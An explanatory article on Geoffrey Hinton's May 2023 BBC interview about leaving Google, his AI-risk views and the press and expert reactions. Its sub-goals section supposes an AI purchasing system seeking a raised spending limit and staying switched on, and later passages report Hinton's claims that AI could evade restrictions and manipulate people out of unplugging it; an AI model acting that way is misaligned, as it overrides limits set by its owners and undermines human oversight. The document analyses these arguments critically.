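# Geoffrey Hinton's BBC News interview on leaving Google (May 2023)

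## Hinton's change of mind and his departure from Google, to 1 May 2023

On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, told BBC News that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. The BBC published its written report, *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, the next day. People remember the interview because Hinton, after fifty years of AI research, told a general audience on the day his resignation became public that chatbots might soon be more intelligent than humans.

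### Neural networks and Hinton's career

A neural network is a program that learns from examples. It consists of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that send numbers to one another through connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and sends a new number onward. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. In training, the developers show the network an example, measure the error in its answer, calculate how much each weight contributed to that error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. After a great many of these corrections, the weights hold what the network has learned.

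Nobody writes that knowledge down as rules, so even the builders of a large network have trouble explaining why it gives a particular answer. Copying the weights also copies everything the network learned, a fact that became important to Hinton later.

A chatbot such as ChatGPT uses a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. Nick Frosst, a former student of Hinton's and co-founder of the AI company Cohere, explained in the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023) that developers train the network by showing it a few words and having it predict the next one. To write a reply, the chatbot predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

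Hinton started working on neural networks in 1972, as a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh, when most AI researchers were trying to program reasoning into computers directly. He recalled in CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past* (2023) that everyone else thought his work was "nonsense". He and other researchers disagreed about whether a big network with no innate knowledge could learn to do things just from data, by changing its connection strengths. In 1986 he co-wrote a paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how much each connection strength contributes to a network's error.

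In 2012, Hinton and two of his students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that recognised images far better than earlier programs did, and the result settled the matter for much of the field. Google bought their small company, DNNresearch, for $44 million in 2013. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for the next ten years. Sutskever later became chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2018 Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

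### From "a very long way off" to "20 years or less"

Hinton had worried about AI for years before 2023, though mostly about what people would do with it. In a 2021 commencement address to the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, which CNN reported on after his resignation, he said that lethal autonomous weapons frightened him much more than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off". He had also worried about political leaders using AI to spread fake news. On 1 May 2023, he told Ben Lazarus of the Spectator, a British magazine, that he had "always kind of ignored" the possibility that AI might wipe out humanity.

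Hinton first gave the wider public his shorter timetable for general-purpose AI on CBS. Brook Silva-Braga interviewed him in Toronto on 1 March 2023, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023), and CBS published its report on 25 March. Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might be "20 years or less". He would not completely rule out five years when Silva-Braga asked whether that was a silly estimate. He thought computers might be close to coming up with ideas for improving themselves, and said people would have to think hard about how to control that. He described the chance of AI wiping out humanity only as "not inconceivable".

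That last remark was widely quoted, usually without its context. Just before it, Hinton had been talking about Vladimir Putin and autonomous weapons, and just after it he said he was worried about a political system in which everybody needed to be sensible. According to CBS News's summary, he saw the bigger issue as a technology that could give a handful of companies or governments enormous power. In a passage that Futurism picked out, he called ChatGPT a kind of "idiot savant" that did not really understand truth. He was worried in the CBS interview, but he did not expect any of this in the next year or two.

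Hinton gave his old estimate as 20 to 50 years on CBS and as "30 to 50 years or even longer" to the New York Times in late April. The first figure was for general-purpose AI and the second for machines smarter than people, which may account for some of the gap, and he was speaking off the cuff both times. He gave no method for either the old numbers or the new one, so they are better read as a report of how far an expert's expectations had moved than as a forecast that someone could check step by step.

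Hinton gives his most concrete reason for changing his mind in *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023). Google's PaLM, a large language model (the kind of next-word network that drives a chatbot), could explain why a joke was funny, and this "shocked" him. To explain an unfamiliar joke, a program has to connect what the words mean with what a listener expects, which looks much more like understanding than like reciting stored text.

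Hinton's change of mind also came from comparing brains with digital networks. He told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in research he had believed that brains were better than the "wimpy attempts" to mimic them, and had assumed that AI would improve as it became more like a brain. He still found the brain remarkable in some respects, because it has about 100 trillion connections and runs on roughly 30 watts, far less power than the computers need. But people pass knowledge to one another slowly, whereas identical digital networks can immediately share what each has learned. He concluded that digital intelligence might be the better kind. The University of Toronto, reporting a talk he gave later that year, gave the same two reasons for his change of mind: the rapid advance of ChatGPT and PaLM, and the advantage digital systems have because people can copy them.

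Accounts differ on when Hinton changed his mind. The Times placed the shift in 2022, as Google and OpenAI began building systems from much larger amounts of data. Time (2023) put it in February 2023 and called it a "slow eureka moment". Both accounts can be true if the systems impressed him in 2022 but he drew the conclusion about brains only the following winter. By either account, he had already changed his mind when CBS interviewed him on 1 March, yet he sounded milder then than he did two months later, possibly because he still worked for Google. "There's inevitable self-censorship if you work for an organisation," he told Lazarus.

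### The race between Microsoft and Google, and the pause letter

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and its success set off a race among the large technology companies. Microsoft, which funded OpenAI's computing, added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Google, whose core business was search, released its own chatbot, Bard. In March 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4, a stronger model. CNN reported that in early tests and a company demonstration, GPT-4 drafted lawsuits, passed standardised exams and turned a hand-drawn sketch into a working website.

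Hinton blamed Microsoft for the race. He said Google had owned chatbots for quite a long time and had behaved responsibly by keeping them from the public, but that a company can hold back like that only while it leads. Once Microsoft had ChatGPT, Google "had to put these things out there". Hinton was defending his former employer, and some of its staff disagreed. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* cites an April Bloomberg report that many people at the company believed there had been "ethical lapses" in its AI development. Hinton's point about competition does not depend on Google's virtue, though, because even a well-meaning leader will drop its caution if keeping it means losing its position to a less cautious rival.

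The best-known attempt to stop the race was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The letter is dated 22 March and reached the news a week later, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count eventually passed 30,000. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while other AI research continued. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, and outside experts were to audit whether developers followed them.

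Bengio signed the pause letter, but Hinton did not, as Prakash (2023) noted in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. He was then employed by Google, one of the companies the signatories were addressing, so his remark about self-censorship may apply here too. He also thought the request was hopeless. "I don't think there's any chance whatsoever of getting a pause," he told Lazarus, explaining that China would carry on if the West stopped. He made a similar point to the BBC.

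### The New York Times story

The Times reporter Cade Metz broke the news on Monday 1 May, drawing on an interview from late April. He wrote that Hinton had given Google notice "last month", meaning April, and VentureBeat and SiliconANGLE both repeated the phrase. Popular Science wrote that Hinton gave notice in March, but its only stated source was the same Times interview, so April is the better date. On Thursday 27 April, Hinton spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet. Hinton declined to say what they had discussed.

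Metz also wrote that a part of Hinton now regretted his life's work. Other reports soon dropped the qualification. Prakash's headline said he "regrets his life's work", and the BBC wrote that he now regretted it. Hinton told the Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. On the day the story appeared, he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets." He explained that the decision to work on AI might turn out to have been unfortunate, but it had been wise at the time, when the benefits looked certain and the risks far away. The two statements are consistent if he regretted how things might turn out but did not think he had chosen badly.

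Hinton told the Times that he expected false photos, videos and text to flood the internet until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". Some fakes were already circulating. A fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket had spread around the world a few weeks earlier, and in the last week of April the Republican National Committee had published invented scenes of a second Biden term. Hinton thought AI would take over the "drudge work" in many jobs, and possibly more than that. He found it "hard to see" how anyone could prevent "the bad actors" from using the technology for bad things, a phrase that the BBC's reporter would ask him to explain. In the longer term, he saw a threat to humanity if AI systems came to write and run computer code on their own. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) also credited him with a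 warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", but those words come from the pause letter.

Hinton argued for urgency by extrapolating from recent progress. "Look at how it was five years ago and how it is now," he told Metz, and he called the prospect of carrying that difference forward "scary". The argument holds only if progress keeps up its pace, and none of the remarks that other outlets quoted from the story explain why it should. His comparison with the brain gives the argument some support. If digital networks already learn in a better way than brains do, as Hinton had come to suspect, there is no obvious reason for them to level off at human ability.

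He also said that companies should not scale these systems up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". That is close to a demand in the pause letter, whose signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only when they were confident that the risks would be manageable. But Hinton did not specify a length of time, a threshold or anyone to enforce the rule. He also told Metz that the competition between the technology giants might be impossible to stop. He thought companies should wait but doubted that they would, so a reader who saw only one of these views could mistake him for a supporter of the pause letter or a fatalist.

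Lazarus arrived at Hinton's house in north London ten minutes after the Times story went up, and asked why he had left. Hinton said the reasons were "complicated". At 75, he found the technical work harder because it meant remembering many fine details. He also wanted to praise Google's conduct, and thought people would more readily believe praise from an outsider. Finally, he wanted to stop censoring himself.

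Many readers took the Times story to mean that Hinton had quit to attack Google, though Metz had reported some praise. Hinton said that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, careful about releasing anything that might cause harm. But "until last year" can easily sound like a complaint about what came after. Hinton objected on Twitter the same day, in a post that Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduced in full. He wrote that Metz had implied he left so that he could criticise Google, when he had actually left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that the company had "acted very responsibly". In follow-up posts, which Truth or Fiction collected, he allowed that he had perhaps overreacted, and said that the Times was "definitely not garbage"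 and that he was "just correcting a nuance".

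## What Hinton told the BBC

### The interview and its versions

Hinton gave the interview on Monday 1 May 2023, the day the Times story came out. The BBC posted a short video from it and, by the early hours of Tuesday, a written report by Zoe Kleinman, its technology editor, and Chris Vallance. The BBC did not say whether either of them conducted the interview. Taylor (2023), in Fortune's *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, dated the interview to Tuesday. That cannot be right, because RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, had already republished the BBC report by just after 3 a.m. London time that day.

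The BBC then rewrote the report. RNZ's copy has the early text, the Saudi Gazette ran what looks like an intermediate version, and the longest version is on the BBC site. The reporters cut some material as they added more, so no version has everything.

| Remark | Early text | Middle text | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton can now "speak freely" | yes | no | no |
| GPT-4's knowledge and reasoning | yes | yes | yes |
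| The Putin example | yes | no | yes |
| Copies that share what they learn | no | yes | yes |
| Wish to praise Google | yes | yes | yes |
| Jeff Dean's statement for Google | no | yes | yes |
| A pause, China and governments | no | no | yes |
| Matt Clifford's comment | no | no | yes |

The Putin example is missing only from the Saudi Gazette copy. In that copy, the quotation just before it has no closing quotation mark, so an editor probably cut the sentence that followed.

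### "Quite scary"

"I can now just speak freely about what I think the dangers might be," Hinton said in the early BBC text. "And some of them are quite scary." In the later versions, the reporters dropped the first sentence and added their own reference to chatbots, writing that he found some of the dangers "of AI chatbots" quite scary. Taylor went further and described a nightmare in which chatbots like ChatGPT begin to seek power, although Hinton's nightmare was about robots. The Independent published a 48-second clip under the headline *AI ‘godfather’ warns of ‘existential risk’ of robotic intelligence after quitting Google*, but the phrase "existential risk" appears nowhere in the BBC's written report.

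Hinton told the BBC that GPT-4 already "eclipses" a person in general knowledge "by a long way". He said it did not reason as well as a person but could do simple reasoning, and he expected it to improve quickly given the rate of progress. As far as he could tell, chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, but he said, "I think they soon may be."

Hinton thought GPT-4 had already passed people in knowledge, and he expected chatbots to pass them later in reasoning and in intelligence as a whole. The reporters blurred this distinction by writing that chatbots could soon overtake the amount of information a human brain holds.

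In 2023, anyone could check the claim about knowledge by asking GPT-4 about tax law and then about organic chemistry. The forecast is harder to assess, since Hinton gave no date and no test of intelligence. He sounded surer in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 2 May, saying, as Taylor reports, that these systems were "very close to it now". But in Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), a television interview from a week later, he compared predicting the future to looking into fog and said he could see nothing beyond about five years.

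### Bad actors and sub-goals

The Times had quoted Hinton on "bad actors", and the BBC asked him to elaborate. He described "a kind of worst-case scenario, kind of a nightmare scenario". He said one could imagine a bad actor like Vladimir Putin deciding "to give robots the ability to create their own sub-goals", and the robots might eventually create a sub-goal such as "I need to get more power".

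A sub-goal is an intermediate aim that a system adopts because it helps to reach the goal it was given. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, Hinton gives the example of a system with the goal of getting from Britain to North America, which can work out for itself that it should get to an airport. This ability is useful because the owner doesn't have to spell out every step, and it is easy to see why an army would want it in a robot.

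More power helps with nearly every goal, unlike getting to an airport, which helps with only a few. Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of purchasing and tells it to have 500 chairs delivered by Friday. The system can spend £1,000 without approval. A manager has to approve anything larger, which can take two days. The system estimates a 60 per cent chance that the chairs will arrive on time if it sends the order to the manager and waits, and a 90 per cent chance if it gets its spending limit raised before ordering. A system that picks the plan with the best chance of success will try to get the higher limit.

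A higher limit still helps if the chairs are replaced with laptops or plane tickets, though the percentages change. The system ends up seeking authority even though its goal was only about furniture or travel. The same reasoning applies to staying switched on, since a system that somebody turns off on Wednesday delivers nothing on Friday.

Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that Hinton spoke at EmTech Digital, an MIT Technology Review conference, two days after the Times story. Hinton said that people have built-in motivations, such as finding food and staying alive, and AI does not. He expected an AI system to seek control anyway, as "a very good subgoal because it helps you achieve other goals". *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* (Sotala, 2023) includes a remark about robots gaining power in the literal sense,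 by rerouting electricity to themselves.

The argument assumes that the system plans ahead and chooses its actions by their results, which a chatbot answering a single question need not do. The system also needs a way to get more power, and the gain has to be worth the trouble. If the company wants ten cheap chairs, the system can buy them, and asking for a higher limit would waste time. Finally, the argument assumes that nothing else in the system's goals outweighs the gain. A system that gave enough weight to respecting its spending limit would reject the second plan, so the argument is strongest where developers cannot reliably build in that restraint. Even then, a higher spending limit threatens nobody, and the danger begins only when a system is capable enough to acquire power that people cannot take back.

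In the example, Putin only gives the robots the ability to create sub-goals. After that, their search for power does not depend on his intentions and might well thwart them. So Hinton answered a question about misuse with a story about loss of control. He later separated the two in a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, telling the podcaster Steven Bartlett that misuse by people and AI "deciding it doesn't need us" were "two completely different kinds of risk".

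Hinton dropped the tyrant from his scenario within days of the BBC interview. At EmTech, Brown reports, he worried that "sooner or later someone will wire into them the ability" to create sub-goals, and he noted that some versions of the technology could already do it. On Hinton's fuller account, an ordinary customer who wants a more useful machine is enough to bring the scenario about, though people who read only the BBC report could easily conclude that it needs a villain.

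### Copies that share what they learn

In the later BBC text, Hinton explained why he thought digital intelligence was "very different from the intelligence we have". Developers can make many copies of a digital system with the same weights, and the copies "can learn separately but share their knowledge instantly". He compared them to 10,000 people: "whenever one person learnt something, everybody automatically knew it". He said this was how chatbots could know so much more than any one person.

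Copies of a network share what they learn by averaging their corrections to each weight. For example, suppose three identical copies have a weight of 0.50, and developers train the first on medical texts, the second on legal texts and the third on recipes. After one batch of examples, the corrections for this weight are +0.06 in the first copy, −0.03 in the second and +0.03 in the third. The average is +0.02, so all three copies change the weight to 0.52. The copies are identical again, and each has been adjusted using all three kinds of text although it trained on only one. In a large network, the same averaging happens for each of its billions of weights. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk that November, describes thousands of identical agents learning from thousands of datasets in this way.

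Averaging works because the copies are identical, so a given weight has the same function in each. No two brains are wired the same way, so a connection strength from one would be meaningless in another, and people have to put what they know into sentences instead. Hinton told Amanpour and Company that sentences carry hundreds of bits a second, while the digital copies share trillions, roughly ten billion times as many.

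Hinton had come to this comparison through research on computers that would work more like brains. In 2022 he coined the term "mortal computation" for learning that is tied to one piece of hardware. What such a machine learns is useful only on that machine. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him as saying that the computation therefore "dies with the hardware". Digital computers need a lot of power and very precise manufacturing to run the same program identically on every machine. The appeal of mortal computation is that analog hardware, which computes with continuously varying physical quantities, could use much less power by exploiting the quirks of each device.

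The drawback is that nobody can copy what an analog computer has learned. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) includes Hinton's summary of a lecture he gave in Cambridge on 25 May. In it, he explained that a younger analog computer would have to learn by mimicking an older one's outputs, which he called "a slow and painful process". He also noted that digital computers can use backpropagation, which scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. A digital network outlives its computer as long as somebody keeps the weights. "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us," he said at EmTech, according to Brown.

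The comparison to 10,000 people overstates how completely the copies share what they learn. In the example above, training on the legal texts would have lowered the weight, but averaging left the second copy with a higher one. With 10,000 copies, each copy's correction makes up only a ten-thousandth of the average, so a fact that appears once in one copy's training data may have almost no effect.

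The pooling also happens during training, not in each chat. If someone told ChatGPT in 2023 that the local library had moved, the weights didn't change. The information could enter the weights only if the developers later trained on that conversation. ChatGPT windows were therefore not all learning from one another, though a BBC reader could easily have taken "instantly" to mean that they were.

Hinton told Amanpour and Company that chatbots know thousands of times more than a person, though they have only about a trillion connection strengths and the brain has 100 trillion. He argued that they must therefore have a better way of getting information into the connections. But a chatbot trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which could explain its wide knowledge even if it learned less than a person does from each page. The argument about copies is stronger because it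 depends only on the fact that many computers can gather experience for one network.

### Why he left Google

Hinton gave the BBC much the same three reasons for leaving Google as he gave Lazarus that day. "I'm 75," he said, "so it's time to retire." He also wanted to speak freely, and he thought his praise of Google, which he called "very responsible", would be "more credible if I don't work for Google". In the early BBC text, he gives his age first among several reasons. The reporters later wrote that he "accepted" that his age had played into the decision, which makes it sound like an admission.

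Hinton wanted to speak freely, but when Hari Sreenivasan of Amanpour and Company asked what he could now say that he couldn't have said a few months before, he replied, "Not much, really." He thought it dishonest to take a company's money and ignore its interests when talking to the media, and leaving freed him from that obligation. Leaving also made his praise of Google more believable, as he had hoped, although someone who has spent ten years at a company can still favour it after the salary stops.

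Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in a statement to the BBC that the company remained "committed to a responsible approach to AI" and was learning to understand emerging risks "while also innovating boldly". He did not address any of Hinton's specific claims.

### His case against a pause

Hinton told the BBC that he did not think "we should stop developing this stuff", because "in the shorter term" he expected AI to do far more good than harm. He also doubted that a pause could work, because if everybody in the United States stopped, "China would just get a big lead". But the same day, DW and others quoted him as having told the Times that companies should not scale up further until they understood whether they could control the technology.

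The two positions are consistent if "developing" and "scaling up" mean different things. Companies could have used GPT-4 in hospitals without training anything larger, and the public would still have had many of the near-term benefits. This is close to what the pause letter asked for, since it set the limit at GPT-4 and called for other AI research to continue. Hinton's point about benefits is a good reason not to stop all work on AI, but the letter did not propose that.

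The point about China is an objection to the letter, or at least to a pause that only American companies observe. It is an equally strong objection to his own advice to the Times, because understanding whether a system is controllable could take far longer than six months, and a Chinese rival that did not wait would gain a larger lead. Hinton could still consistently believe that everyone ought to wait and that one country waiting alone would achieve nothing. He seems to have thought roughly this, since Brown reports that he said at EmTech that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it while companies and countries were competing.

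At the same event he said that everybody was "in the same boat" on the existential threat and ought to be able to cooperate. On Amanpour and Company he compared this to the Cold War, when rivals worked together to prevent a nuclear war that neither wanted. If he was right, China had its own reasons to accept a limit, and the argument about China's lead is weaker than it seemed on the BBC. He did not explain how competing governments would come to cooperate.

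In the same programme, on 9 May, Hinton proposed that the world keep developing AI but spend about as much on controlling it as on building it. He roughly estimated that 99 per cent of the money was going into building it. He thought AI was too useful to stop developing, because it could help read medical scans, design materials for solar cells and predict floods. He thought the pause letter might have been a sensible way to get media attention, but that a pause was not a sensible thing to ask for.

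Hinton told the BBC that he was an expert on the science, not on policy, and that governments were responsible for making sure that developers put "a lot of thought into how to stop it going rogue". A week later, on Amanpour and Company, he assigned more of this responsibility to the companies. He said governments should require labels on AI-generated material, but the researchers who build a system are best placed to learn how to control it, because they can run many small experiments on it while developing it.

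Matt Clifford, the chairman of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, took a similar view of the spending when he spoke to the BBC in a personal capacity. He saw "an enormous upside" in AI but called on the world to invest "heavily and urgently in AI safety and control". He also said that Hinton's announcement "underlines the rate at which AI capabilities are accelerating", though strictly it is evidence only of what one well-informed scientist believed about that rate.

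### The BBC's framing

In all three versions, the reporters called Hinton's interview with the Times "a statement" and wrote that he regretted his work, leaving out Metz's qualification that a part of him did. These changes make Hinton sound more penitent than he was. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, a news item for AI specialists, kept the "part of him".

The BBC's explanation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more serious problem. The BBC told readers they were seeing the rise of AGI, "which can be trained to do a number of things within a remit", and gave ChatGPT as the example. Researchers generally use the term for a system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can, so it should not be limited to a fixed remit. By the BBC's definition, AGI had already arrived. But Hinton had told CBS in March that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and in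 the BBC interview he said that GPT-4 still reasoned less well than people do.

The reporters also described neural networks as "similar to the human brain in the way they learn and process information". Hinton had assumed something close to this for most of his career, but later in the article he explains why he had stopped believing it. The article ends with the BBC's own comparison of AI to a speeding train that might one day start building its own tracks. Hinton's quoted remarks contain nothing like it.

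## Reception and the wave of AI warnings in May 2023

### How the BBC quotations spread

Many people read Hinton's BBC remarks in other outlets. On the morning of 2 May, New York time, Taylor put the "nightmare scenario" in the headline of a Fortune story and added quotations from the Times and MIT Technology Review. The Associated Press, whose stories appear in newspapers around the world, got no new comment from Hinton that day. He said he would talk more at a conference on Wednesday, and the agency used what he had told others. Its story, which The Christian Science Monitor ran as *Heed the warning signs?*, includes the "quite scary" dangers and the forecast that chatbots may soon be more intelligent than people. It doesn't mention sub-goals, so readers got Hinton's conclusion without his reasoning.

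Press reports changed Hinton's nightmare scenario as they repeated it. Taylor replaced his robots with chatbots that begin to seek power. Six days later, Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, wrote of chatbots that "are used to seek power". Taylor's wording suggests a machine out of control, while Daniel's suggests a person misusing a tool. Daniel also credited the BBC with a remark Hinton had made to the Times, that it was hard to stop bad actors.

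### The other interviews

Hinton told the BBC why an AI system might seek power, but said little about why people would fail to stop it. Korn reports in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’* that Hinton gave CNN's Jake Tapper three reasons on 2 May. He said that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, that AI will find ways around the restrictions people put on it because it can write programs, and that it will be very good at manipulation, having learned that from people.

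Hinton's claim about intelligence and control is an argument from analogy, and it has exceptions. Many managers control cleverer employees, though the employee's advantage is small and the manager has the company's authority. Hinton told Tapper that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle", an odd phrase given that he had just spent two days defending Google.

Hinton discussed manipulation at greater length at EmTech on 3 May. He said that AI systems will have read every novel and all of Machiavelli, and that even if they can't pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". According to Brown, he added that anyone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there, apparently a reference to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. This is also his answer to the common suggestion that people could switch off a dangerous system, since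 the system might talk them out of it. But reading about manipulation doesn't necessarily make a system able to do it, and he offered no evidence that a chatbot of 2023 could.

The EmTech talk was also much bleaker than the BBC interview. Hinton thought it "quite conceivable" that humanity was a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence, and that digital intelligence might keep people around for a while to run the power stations. He said he had no simple solution and was not sure there was one.

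In his interview with MIT Technology Review, published on 2 May, Hinton mentioned bad actors who might use AI to manipulate elections or stir up violence. He also addressed the common objection that chatbots make things up. According to *Developing a Grounded View of AI* (2025), he regarded this as a feature rather than a bug, and had once expected computers to be either right or wrong. People also misremember things and fill in the gaps, so a chatbot's inventions don't prove that it lacks intelligence, though they do make it unreliable.

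On Friday 5 May, Hinton told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. He said climate change was also a huge risk, but the obvious remedy was to stop burning carbon, whereas with AI it was "not at all clear what you should do". The headline on Daniel's story called AI the bigger threat, although Hinton had said only that it might be more urgent.

Hinton told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". In a tweet on 5 May he proposed that people keep developing AI but put "comparable resources into making sure it's safe", and he repeated the proposal four days later on PBS's Amanpour and Company. This was the closest he came to proposing a policy in these interviews, and the BBC report includes nothing similar. By then he was known well beyond the usual audience for computer science. Hinton told Wired that "Snoop gets it" after the rapper Snoop Dogg cited his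 view that AI was not safe.

### Bengio, Gomez and LeCun

Yoshua Bengio told the Associated Press on 3 May, in a story that Fortune carried, that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton. He called Hinton a pessimist and himself more of an optimist, and doubted that simply saying "We're doomed" would help.

Bengio's main concern was misuse by people, whereas Hinton's that week was AI taking control for itself. Bengio feared that people would exploit chatbots for disinformation, cyber attacks and attempts to destabilise democracies. He thought the latest models could already pass for human in conversation, at least on the surface, which would make such abuse hard to spot.

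Aidan Gomez disagreed with Hinton. As a 20-year-old intern at Google, Gomez had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. By 2023 he ran Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton had invested. He said the fears were "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do and relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination". As an example, he cited the idea that chatbots would somehow get access to nuclear weapons and cause an extinction. He thought such talk harmed practical efforts to make policy.

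At EmTech, Hinton said he expected AI to act through the people it persuaded, so his scenario didn't depend on a chatbot getting hold of nuclear weapons. Gomez was right that the systems of 2023 could not do anything like this, but Hinton had himself told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people. Their actual disagreement was about how fast the systems would improve, and neither gave much of an argument for his view in the remarks that reporters quoted.

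Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and worked at Meta, was more dismissive. At the end of the month, the BBC report *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* quoted his tweet that AI researchers most commonly react to "these prophecies of doom" by "face palming". There is some evidence against this claim about his colleagues. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. A researcher who gives those odds does not expect doom but probably doesn't find the question ridiculous.

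### Mitchell and Whittaker

Two former Google employees objected to Hinton being the one to give the warning. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead the company's AI ethics team, told the Associated Press that Hinton should have spoken out during his ten years at Google, especially in 2020, when the company forced out Timnit Gebru. Gebru had studied the harms of large language models before ChatGPT existed. Mitchell, whom Google forced out soon after Gebru, called it a privilege that Hinton could skip over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

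Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She had organised Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones. She says Google pushed her out in 2019, while the company says she chose to leave. She said she had not seen Hinton at any of the rallies, and argued that anyone who stays quiet while a company punishes its critics helps make criticism dangerous.

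Hinton drew further criticism when he said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker replied that the harms were existential for the people who suffered them, including Black people, disabled people and workers in precarious jobs. Hinton had also said it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Whittaker agreed that it was easier but did not accept that it was more effective, because employees who stay can refuse as a group to do the work.

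His silence is relevant to his praise of Google, which he had hoped people would find more credible once he had left, but not to whether AI will seek power. Mitchell and Whittaker knew how the company treated internal critics and would not have described Google as "very responsible."

The charge that Hinton passed over present harms is partly fair. He had talked to the Times about fake pictures and lost jobs, which were already being widely discussed. But he does not mention discrimination, Mitchell's first example, in the remarks these outlets quoted.

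Whittaker also suspected that people listened to Hinton because of who he was. She said the earliest and most specific warnings had come from women, particularly Black women, and the public took notice only on "hearing it from the father". This fits an older study, cited by Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, in which women made up 6 per cent of the AI experts in 30 years of British and American coverage. The field had few women, which may account for part of that figure.

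Hinton's argument about the danger does not require AI to be conscious, so Whittaker did not rebut it by saying she saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness". A purchasing system, for example, could try to get its spending limit raised without being aware of anything. She also said that people could still unplug the servers. On this the two did disagree, because Hinton expected a sufficiently clever system to manipulate the people who could unplug it.

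### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Whittaker thought Hinton's warnings distracted people from the handful of corporations that controlled the technology. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, had told the BBC much the same about disaster scenarios in general. He said AI was nowhere near capable enough to make them realistic, and that they had drawn attention away from near-term harms. The editors of Nature made a similar argument that summer. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their advice to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

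In one version of this causal claim, talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts hype and investment, and these draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the talk of extinction. More investment in AI also does not automatically mean less concern about its harms.

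Hoes and Gilardi tested the argument in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read five news headlines and opening lines about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

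The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group of that experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

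This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias, but it is weaker evidence about governments. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could express concern about one without giving up concern about the other, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

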